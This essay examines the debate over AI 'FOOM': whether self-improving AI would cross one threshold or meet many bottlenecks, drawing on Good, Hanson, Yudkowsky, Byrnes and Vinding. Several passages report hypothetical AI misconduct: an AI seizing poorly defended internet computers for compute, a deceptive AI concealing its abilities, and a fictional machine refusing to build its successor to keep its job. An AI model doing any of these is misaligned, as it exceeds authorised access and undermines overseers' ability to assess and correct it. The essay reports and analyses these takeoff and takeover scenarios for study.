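# Would AI self-improvement cross a single threshold or meet many bottlenecks? The FOOM argument and its critics

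## What the dispute is about

The dispute is about what happens when artificial intelligence becomes good enough to take over the work of improving artificial intelligence. Defenders of the FOOM argument expect that an AI which passes some critical level of ability will improve itself repeatedly, using each improved version to make the next, and within a short time leave every other AI project, and humanity, far behind. Critics argue that technical progress depends on many inputs at once, such as ideas, instruments, factories, energy and skilled people, and that any of these can become a bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it holds back the rest. They therefore expect that no single level of ability in a single machine will set off runaway improvement.

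FOOM is a fast, local rise in the ability of one AI system or project, driven by self-improvement, that outruns the rest of the world. Two related terms are broader. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, whether or not humans take part. An intelligence explosion is a great speedup in AI progress caused by this feedback, with years of progress happening in months or less. Thousands of firms could share in an intelligence explosion, in which case it would not be FOOM. The dispute therefore involves three questions that need separate answers: whether there is a threshold, how fast progress becomes, and whether one project pulls away from the others.

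### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

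Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also guessed that the machine would probably need a very large artificial neural network, and that guess has held up much better.

The paper's claim about cost gets less attention than its definition but matters as much. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. If he was right, the distance from human level to far beyond it is short. An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), makes the same argument with a different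 cost estimate. It imagines engineers who begin with a machine whose inborn intelligence matches a small lizard's. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, but from there "a further small percentage increase in cost" would buy a baby Newton. The engineers would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow, by which Good meant development far faster than any before. Both cost estimates are guesses, and Good was open about how speculative the work was.

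The 1962 essay also contains an early version of the opposing view. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to work through them.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats every human at every intellectual task. It leaves open whether the process could begin earlier, how much better each successor would be, how long each would take to build, and whether one owner would hold them all. It also only implies that the process repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the repetition explicitly, with a first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better than the last at AI research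 and at everything else.

### The 2008 debate and the word FOOM

The FOOM argument got its name in a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time, from June to December 2008, mostly in the last two months. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

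"Foom" imitates the sound of something going up in a rush. It is shorthand for a "hard takeoff", or sudden, intelligence explosion and is not an acronym, according to a reply to a reader on the page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* on LessWrong, a discussion site. Hanson used the word in the title of a November 2008 post, "AI Go Foom", which tried to summarise Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky replied with his own summary, in which the growth curve of a self-improving AI is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

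In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Extrapolating from earlier accelerations in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, Hanson suggested that the next one might bring growth with a doubling time of a week to a month, but he doubted that this growth would be confined to one machine.

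Yudkowsky and Hanson debated that question directly at their second meeting, in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the vote was 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour before the debate and 33 to 32 in Hanson's favour afterwards. The second count had twenty fewer votes, so the result doesn't settle the question, and Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. The 2013 book includes a transcript of the debate and a technical report, Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which takes Good's paper as its starting point.

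In later use, "FOOM" tends to imply a particular scenario. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes the typical version, in which a small team builds a system that goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within a very short time.

### Feedback that fades and feedback that grows

Both sides are arguing about a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input. A familiar example is a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the sound becomes a howl. Ord uses this example to make a point about timing. If the microphone is thirty metres from the speaker, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps of that length.

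Whether the howl starts at all depends on one number: how loud the sound comes back compared with how loud it went out. The same arithmetic works for inventions. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. The first brings 0.9 more, those bring 0.81, those bring 0.729, and the total levels off:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 10$$

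If each improvement leads to 1.1 others, each round is bigger than the one before, and the chain never dies out. Counting the first improvement as a round, the total is about 16 after ten rounds and about 1,160 after fifty. If each improvement leads to only 0.9 others, the total is about 6.5 after ten rounds and just under ten after fifty.

The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 would be hard to detect in any real research programme. Ord objects more generally that feedback models are extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline, while the available measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

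Growth can be slow even when the number is above one. At 1.1, the count of new improvements in each round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes about seven weeks if each round lasts a week, or seven years if each lasts a year. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term that researchers already use for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The number may also change over time, falling as researchers exhaust the easy discoveries or rising as AI takes on more of the work. The loop could run through the whole economy rather than inside one laboratory, with one firm's chips improving another firm's software, which then helps a third firm design chips.

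### Four meanings of "the threshold"

A threshold is a level of some quantity at which behaviour changes in kind. People who argue about FOOM often don't say which quantity they mean, and it could be any of at least four.

Sometimes the proposed threshold is a mind's ability to redesign itself. Humans can study and train, but they cannot replace parts of their brains with better ones. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky complained that the brain is "not end-user modifiable". An AI could in principle read and rewrite its own code. Taken alone, this is a weak threshold, because software crossed it long ago. A compiler turns human-written code into instructions for a machine, and an optimising compiler can process its own source code and come out faster, but repeating the process does not keep making it faster. Yudkowsky raised this case in 2008 as something that an account of self-improvement has to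 explain.

Sometimes the threshold is a level of general ability that unlocks the other abilities. Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience that he expected one project to cross "the threshold for intelligence" much as the ancestors of humans had. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, because getting 90 per cent of the digits right does not reach 90 per cent of the person. Hanson was sceptical that a difference in mental architecture explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He did grant a sharp threshold for whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a computer model of it. The emulation does not work until the model is right, and then it works as well as the person. The two therefore agreed that a technology can have such a threshold, but disagreed about whether AI built by ordinary engineering has one.

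A third quantity is the share of AI research that AI performs, and the threshold is full automation. Ord lists early steps, including AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks, helped write code for new AI systems, and ran experiments to improve existing ones. As long as people do some essential part of the work, their number and speed of thought limit the pace. Full automation removes that limit, but not the wait for chips and experimental results.

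The last sense is the strength of the feedback, with the threshold at the point where each improvement leads to one more. This strength depends on the whole loop, including its hardware, data and people, so examining a single mind could not reveal it. Yudkowsky's "flat or FOOM" remark reads most naturally in this sense, and his telephone number in the sense of general ability, but the two senses are easy to confuse.

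AI could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. A laboratory might automate its research completely with a feedback strength of only 0.9, in which case progress would surge and then stall. (Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement deliberately includes cases where the gains fizzle out.) Or the feedback strength might pass 1 while people still do half the work, and progress would start to accelerate without anyone noticing when. A machine might also match a gifted human in every area but cost so much to run that it adds little to its human colleagues' research. Evidence of a sudden jump in general ability, if there is any, would therefore do little to reduce uncertainty about the feedback strength.

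### Two senses of intelligence

The word "intelligence" causes a similar difficulty. The philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests are meant to measure, from the ability to achieve a wide range of goals by any means. Both sides agree that the first contributes to the second, but they disagree about how much. Putting a spacecraft on the moon, for example, takes clever engineers, but also foundries, fuel plants, precision instruments and many people who know how to use them.

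If reaching goals depends almost entirely on cognitive ability, then a machine that outthinks people will also be better at reaching goals in general, including building a better machine, and Good's inference follows easily. Vinding believes instead that cognitive ability is one important factor among many. In that case, the same machine removes one limit on progress but soon meets the next, so there is less reason to expect a sudden change when it surpasses its makers.

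Good's paper uses both senses of intelligence without distinguishing them. It defines an ultraintelligent machine by its intellectual activities, which is the individual sense. But Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". Somebody has to mine the materials for that equipment, manufacture it and deliver it. This is a minor practical detail if intelligence means individual ability, but it is most of the difficulty if intelligence means the power to achieve goals.

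The two readers will also look for different evidence. Scores on reasoning tests are direct evidence of individual ability, but assessing the wider power to achieve goals also requires evidence of how quickly better reasoning leads to better chips, medicines and machines.

### What hangs on the answer

Who is right affects how much warning there would be and whether one actor could pull ahead of all the others. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next would take away society's opportunity to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs do. He adds that a wider gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

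Neither danger requires a threshold. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without otherwise changing its course, so each year brings a decade of progress at the old rate. A competitor three months behind would then be two and a half years behind at the old rate, and a regulator who needs a year to respond would be responding to AI that was ten years out of date by the same measure. A true FOOM would be worse on both counts, because the leader's advantage would grow with each round of self-improvement, and the last system people could safely learn from might be only days older than one they could not control. If progress instead depends on many inputs that no single project owns, weaker systems will cause trouble first, and rivals will have time to buy or copy what they lack.

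## The case for a single threshold

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. That could be true even if each improvement were slight and the improvements dwindled to nothing, so the argument for an explosion needs another premise. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, which he called the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky quotes the version from Chalmers's 2012 reply to critics, in which an increase in intelligence among systems of a certain class yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

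Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the people who built it. If proportionality holds, it can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The tenth machine would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the original builders, and the fiftieth about 117 times. Suppose instead that each gain is half the one before: 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever 22 per cent more intelligent than the original builders. Chalmers's premise rules out this case. It doesn't specify how long each step takes, and it allows for a ceiling because it covers only a certain class of systems.

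*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 report, is about the same question, which he calls the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can use its present ability to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and the return is the ability it gains. The report sketches three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of effort. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work might get 3 back, and adding those 3 to its effort would raise the return to just 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs behave like the present world economy, where reinvestment produces steady exponential growth and no single participant matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an intelligence explosion, returns are large and come quickly.

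### Turning the optimiser on itself

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting large returns is that an AI could work on the thing that does the work. Natural selection built human brains, and human brains built up knowledge and tools, but the tools never went back into brain design. Farming and science made people more numerous and better informed without giving anyone faster neurons. In December 2008 Yudkowsky compared the change to a bond. An owner who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, while an owner who reinvests it earns interest on the interest. If *I* is ability and *m* a constant, closing the loop replaces steady improvement with improvement in proportion to the ability already reached:

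$$\frac{dI}{dt} = m \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{dI}{dt} = mI$$

Yudkowsky offered these equations as an illustration and doubted that anything so simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

Some of his readers replied that the loop had been closed for decades, since engineers use computers to design computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts from that December, proposes a test, which is to estimate how much later Intel's next chips would arrive if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the designs. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not answer because he had never worked at Intel. It is still the right test, because a loop can exist but be very weak.

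The loop would be stronger if the engineers ran on the chips. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, retells a thought experiment from the 2013 report about minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd if they still needed a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds. Alexander adds that other inputs would become the main constraint long before the time fell that far, and the critics' objections concern those inputs. Yudkowsky puts less weight on speed than on better algorithms.

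From this he derives what the report calls a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy. A self-improving mind that is too weak finds a few improvements and stalls. His example in 2008 was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, got noticeably better, and then stalled. A mind that is strong enough finds improvements that help it find more, and takes off. Some minds in between must make slow, steady progress, but Yudkowsky thinks this border "need not be wide", and that any mind inside it would be moving towards takeoff.

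That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the returns. Suppose ability grows as the square root of all the improving work so far, a mild case of diminishing returns. With steady effort from outside, ability would rise more and more slowly. If the AI's own ability sets the amount of effort, the growing effort offsets the diminishing returns, and ability rises at a constant pace indefinitely. Even exponential growth could be slow, because *m* sets the rate and the equation allows a value that gives a doubling time of twenty years.

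Yudkowsky answers that the historical record rules out sharply diminishing returns, since natural selection did not need ten times as long for each further improvement to hominid brains. He also thinks minds could be much more capable than ours. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write software with brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting neighbours. He argues that there is no known reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. This is a good argument against a ceiling at that level, but it leaves open how hard further improvement would be.

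### Insights and spare hardware

Progress would also be jumpier than the equations suggest because discoveries differ enormously in what they make possible. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a cascade as one development leading to another of a different kind, as farming led to settled trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus is the standard example. Someone who uses insight to improve a mind can therefore make in one step a change that natural selection would have to build up one mutation at a time.

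The insight that matters most for FOOM is an understanding of AI itself. Yudkowsky expected a sharp change once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own code. This threshold in research ability is the most definite candidate in the 2008 posts. But *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* also concedes that insights don't repeat. Nobody can repeat Newton's discovery to get a calculus twice as powerful. An AI that learned AI theory might gain a great deal at once and then face harder problems, so the sharp change alone doesn't establish that the feedback would sustain itself.

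The other consideration is unused hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented more, it might have ten thousand times the computing power. Even if that made it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement to its code would then run on the whole of the larger system, which might be enough to make the gains from successive improvements grow instead of shrink. He also suspected that the speed of chips was going to waste. They ran at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so the right software might bring high-grade thought up to computer speed all at once.

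The hardware argument is strongest for an AI that uses only a small fraction of the computing power it could obtain. An AI that already occupies a large part of the world's best data centres cannot multiply its hardware by ten thousand unless someone builds more chips.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky used the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, on 2 December 1942, to show how a smooth process can have a sharp threshold. Enrico Fermi's team had stacked uranium and graphite in a court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

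Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Once the 57th was in place, his team held the reaction down with rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium, then drew the last rod out in steps. At each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, until he shut the pile down. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, gives *k* for this reaction as 1.0006 and compares it with 0.9994.

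At 0.9994, each neutron starts a chain that adds up to about 1,667 neutrons and then dies out. At 1.0006, the average chain has no such limit. So the threshold is real, and a very small change in the pile was enough to cross it. The same figures also give the number of generations, *n*, that the neutrons needed to double:

$$1.0006^{\,n} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006} \approx 1{,}155$$

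The pile took two minutes, or 1,155 generations, to double, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. It grew quickly because its generations were so short, even though each was only 0.06 per cent larger than the last. A loop of AI research with the same multiplication factor, 1.0006, would take 96 years to double if each generation took a month, and a little over three years if each took a day. Over the first hundred generations, it would grow by 6 per cent, while a loop with a factor of 0.9994 would shrink by 6 per cent, and anyone watching would struggle to tell the two apart.

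The tenth of a second is an average over two very different groups of neutrons. Most are prompt neutrons, which come out the moment an atom splits, but about 0.6 per cent come later, from the decay of the fragments. Yudkowsky calculates that *k* for the prompt neutrons alone was 0.9946, below the threshold of 1. The pile needed the late neutrons to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could grow only at their pace. By his figures, if *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did with the same *k* overall. In a nuclear weapon *k* may be about 2.3, so the number of neutrons more than doubles each generation.

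For AI, this means that FOOM requires the quick part of the loop to exceed 1 by itself, not just *k* as a whole. This is why Yudkowsky's explosion scenario calls for a "prompt" *k* far above 1, with the AI rewriting its software and getting hold of existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. A footnote in the 2013 report gives the reason in terms of investment. A return of 100-fold after a year is much worse than a return of 1.001-fold every hour, which compounds over the year to more than 6,000-fold. But if AI progress sustains itself only when the loop includes new chip factories, the AI will be in the position of Fermi's pile. It will have crossed a threshold but will grow only as fast as the factories can be built.

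Another difference is that each layer of uranium does the same thing, while a programmer who has improved a piece of code must find a different improvement next. The 2008 post acknowledges this and calls the analogy inexact, and the 2013 report disclaims any argument by analogy. A further difference supports Yudkowsky's side, because a capable agent would look for a way around an obstacle to its growth, whereas uranium does not push the control rod back out.

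A reader of the 2008 post made what seems to me the best objection, so to speak, from the floor.

The reader pointed out that Fermi could use a theory to predict which layer would make the pile critical, and that Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI. The story also didn't contradict Hanson's view. The pile shows that a gradual change in a feedback loop can have an abrupt result, but it can't settle whether AI research is such a loop or where its threshold lies.

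### From a threshold to a single winner

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related point, the crossover, beyond which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* groups Bostrom with Yudkowsky as writers who thought self-improvement could begin at a certain threshold. But the crossover need not bring a sudden change. If the developers contribute a fixed amount and the AI contributes in proportion to its ability, progress accelerates before the crossover and continues along the same curve after it.

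A fast loop would also help explain why one project might leave the rest behind. During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that make competitors' results more unequal, and Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. A faster loop turns the same head start into a larger lead. Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, with one three months behind. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 8,000. This assumes that the second project cannot copy the first, and a faster loop leaves less time for copying.

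### How the view has changed

Since 2008 Yudkowsky has relied less on self-improvement in his argument. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he observed that programs that play the board game Go had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

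The proposed threshold has also moved down. Good's argument began with a machine that beats every human at everything, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that an intelligence explosion needs far less. In a September 2021 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, he said that a system well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be enough. He thought von Neumann himself could very likely start an explosion if he had access to his own source code, could run some of his thoughts at high speed and could try out altered copies of himself. Yudkowsky was less sure about systems below that level, though he thought an AI made of separate, testable parts might start the process while still less intelligent than a human in some ways.

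In the same exchange he separated two claims that his earlier posts had tended to conflate. He was confident that a sufficiently able system could improve itself to superintelligence. He also thought it possible that, before this, AI would improve rapidly just because developers gave it more computing power. Tallinn argued that if the threshold is close to human ability, then humans have ended up right beside it without crossing it, which limits how sharp it can be.

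Yudkowsky has since said that AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, because scaling has worked so well without self-improvement. This makes his position more consistent with the AI of the 2020s, but harder to test. A rapid rise in ability is no longer evidence for a strong feedback loop, since by his account it can happen without one.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

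In June 2025, Byrnes argued for a sharp, local takeoff that does not depend on recursive self-improvement. He expects that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that does, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The threshold in this version is the discovery of that algorithm by researchers, and no AI has to reach a particular level of capability first.

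Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units, that starts out nearly random. Nobody knows how it works. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet the same design, unmodified, let humans invent farming, science and rockets. So a compact and very general learning algorithm exists, and researchers have not found it.

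Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of the new kind could train and run on something like a single consumer graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing power that language models took to train in 2022. He thinks it might take between zero and thirty person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that far surpasses humans, so a team of thirty could do it in a year. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario built on language models, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. If he is right, the hardware argument of 2008 becomes strong again, because the new AI would need only a tiny fraction of the world's chips.

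One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are huge, but offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. By his account, confusion in the field lasted for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework, so even a simple solution can take a long time to find. Byrnes expects language models to be at most a helpful tool in the search for the next kind of AI.

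The cortex shows that general learning is possible with a compact design, but it gives little reason to think that the last stage of the work will take thirty person-years rather than thirty thousand. Byrnes presents the figure of thirty as a guess. A low training cost does not by itself favour a single winner. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known, so one project would pull ahead only if it crossed the gap before the others learned the method.

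### What the view predicts

Believers in a single threshold do not expect the decisive AI system to follow a slightly weaker one that is nearly as useful. Alexander compares this to nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not, and to the Wright brothers, who built an aeroplane that could fly rather than a failed design with four times the wingspan. Yudkowsky's example was Bitcoin, which did not follow a cryptocurrency from a year earlier with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. On this view, the AI system just before the decisive one would do much less than a tenth of what its successor does. Rival views imply a series of valuable intermediate systems that transform one industry after another.

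Smooth progress on tests would not refute the prediction. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Economic statistics might also show very little before the threshold, because slow regulators could keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI could conceal its abilities. These points are reasonable, but each removes a way to show that the view is wrong.

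The clearest tests of the single-threshold view concern the feedback from self-improvement. If the view is right, AI progress should be able to accelerate sharply while the supply of chips stays fixed, and the leading project's advantage should widen even when its rivals have similar hardware and know the same published methods. Self-improving systems should also pass quickly through the border between stalling and exploding. If AI did more and more of the research on AI for many years, while progress quickened only moderately and several projects kept pace, that would be very hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that the border is narrow. Byrnes could easily accept such a period, because he does not expect the decisive algorithm to come from that process.

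## The case for many bottlenecks

Critics of the single-threshold view point out that self-improvement is already common. Engineers use computers to design computers and machine tools to make machine tools, yet no workshop or company has gained a lead over the rest of the world this way. They argue that anyone who expects an AI project to do so needs to explain what would be different.

### A company that improves its own tools

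Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. He said that one type of tool aids another if people use it to improve the other. Tools can aid each other in a circle, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the tools can improve together very fast. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and thought such storms usually end quickly. By his count in Hanson and Yudkowsky, no more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy.

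Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that rapidly improve one another. It would sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs were low enough to dominate most industries, it would suddenly enter them and in effect take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

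The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people understood so early what computers could do for the people who build them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

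Yudkowsky answered that past tools never replaced the toolmaker. A word processor makes typing easier, but the writer still has to think of the sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing went into using the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. A small team also relies mostly on progress made by others. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its members 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent. An AI that could do the thinking itself might take over a growing share of the outsiders' work. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that a computer mouse will never write an operating system by itself, whereas a self-improving AI would be able to produce its successor without help. Hanson replied by asking why such an AI would be so much more autonomous than a team with self-improving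 tools.

Yudkowsky's reply explains Engelbart's failure well, but it sets a demanding condition for FOOM. A project must itself carry out most of the processes that drive its growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that a software group buys its chips and electricity from others and cannot improve what it buys. He thought that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, might one day let a group supply itself. Even then, he noted, self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 99 per cent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip, so a single country might never acquire the complete technology overnight. Automated research could also arrive in small steps.

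### Intelligence as a collection of skills

Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, each suited to particular kinds of work, and evolution has given people many good ones. Since most tasks need many modules, someone who does well at one task will tend to do well at others, even if the quality of each module varies independently. Scores on different tasks can therefore be correlated even if there is no single thing to improve.

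Hanson expected machines to surpass people at nearly every mental task eventually, but he objected to the scenario he called a local explosion. In it, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat, and within weeks the machine is strong enough to take over the world. To do that, it would have to out-innovate everyone else combined, which would take better versions of thousands of modules. Outsiders are also trying to write better software, and better software helps them write more. If this feedback is nearly as strong outside the project as inside, it gives the project little advantage. Secrecy would stop rivals from copying the improvements, but it would also cost the project the revenue it needs to grow.

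In 2008, Hanson listed factors that help show when a leader might pull far ahead of its competitors. The gap narrows when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when they buy from one another, since a winner's gains then also reach its suppliers. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

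He compared the idea of a lone superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Knowing that "industry" was coming, would be powerful and involved iron and coal, they might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. But industry needed thousands of inventions, in thousands of places, and thousands of people to run it.

Hanson argues that an AI's architecture, or overall design, matters less than its accumulated content, the many things it knows and can do. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. Getting many details right mattered more. A small team might stumble on a better architecture, but it is much less likely to stumble on thousands of well-made details.

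Later progress in AI only partly supports this argument. Language models get much of their ability from text that millions of people wrote, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But they acquire thousands of skills through one general training method, without a team to build each module, so a better method can improve many skills at once. Hanson also wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". This was a very bad forecast, since twelve years later AI rivals skilled professionals at programming and many other kinds of mental work. The mistake seems to come from picturing programmers who write and adapt modules one by one. His point about competitors holds up better, because a general training method is useful to every company that learns it.

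### One limit among many

In 2022 Vinding extended the argument from software to technology as a whole, using his distinction between cognitive ability and the wider power to achieve goals to build two simple models of growth. In Model 1, cognitive ability is by far the main limit, so the economy may double in months or weeks once machines surpass people at enough mental skills. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one of several limits, along with energy, scientific instruments, manufacturing equipment and the like. Under this model, machines overtake people at one skill after another over many decades, and growth stays close to its existing trend.

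In Model 2, technology is a network of tools, and the most advanced tools of each period help people make the next ones. If combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people rebuilt them. In this model, recursive self-improvement has been happening for centuries across the whole network, rather than inside one machine.

Vinding asks believers in a threshold why growth should take off once computers surpass people at one more set of skills, since it didn't when they surpassed people at arithmetic. Computers have been far better than people at calculation since about 1950 and now help to design almost everything, yet the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1960s. Vinding doubts that planning or programming will be different, because making better hardware depends largely on the hardware manufacturers already have, and better plans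 cannot replace it.

A good reply to this question uses the critics' own arithmetic. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), observes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can go at most ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, speeding up 99 per cent allows up to a hundredfold gain, and speeding up all of it removes the limit. We should therefore expect only a modest effect from computers taking over calculation while people did the rest of research, and that effect is little evidence of what happens when machines take over the last human step. The reply works only if thinking makes up nearly all of what remains. If the last tenth consists of building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish, a better thinker may not shorten it much.

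A clever enough mind might also remove a bottleneck or find a way round it. Another reader of Hanson's blog gave two examples. The nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis cut hospital deaths by getting doctors to wash their hands, which took no new invention. Malcolm McLean changed world trade by developing container shipping, which made the box the unit of transport. Both ideas brought large gains, though containers also needed new ships, cranes and ports before they could carry much of the world's trade.

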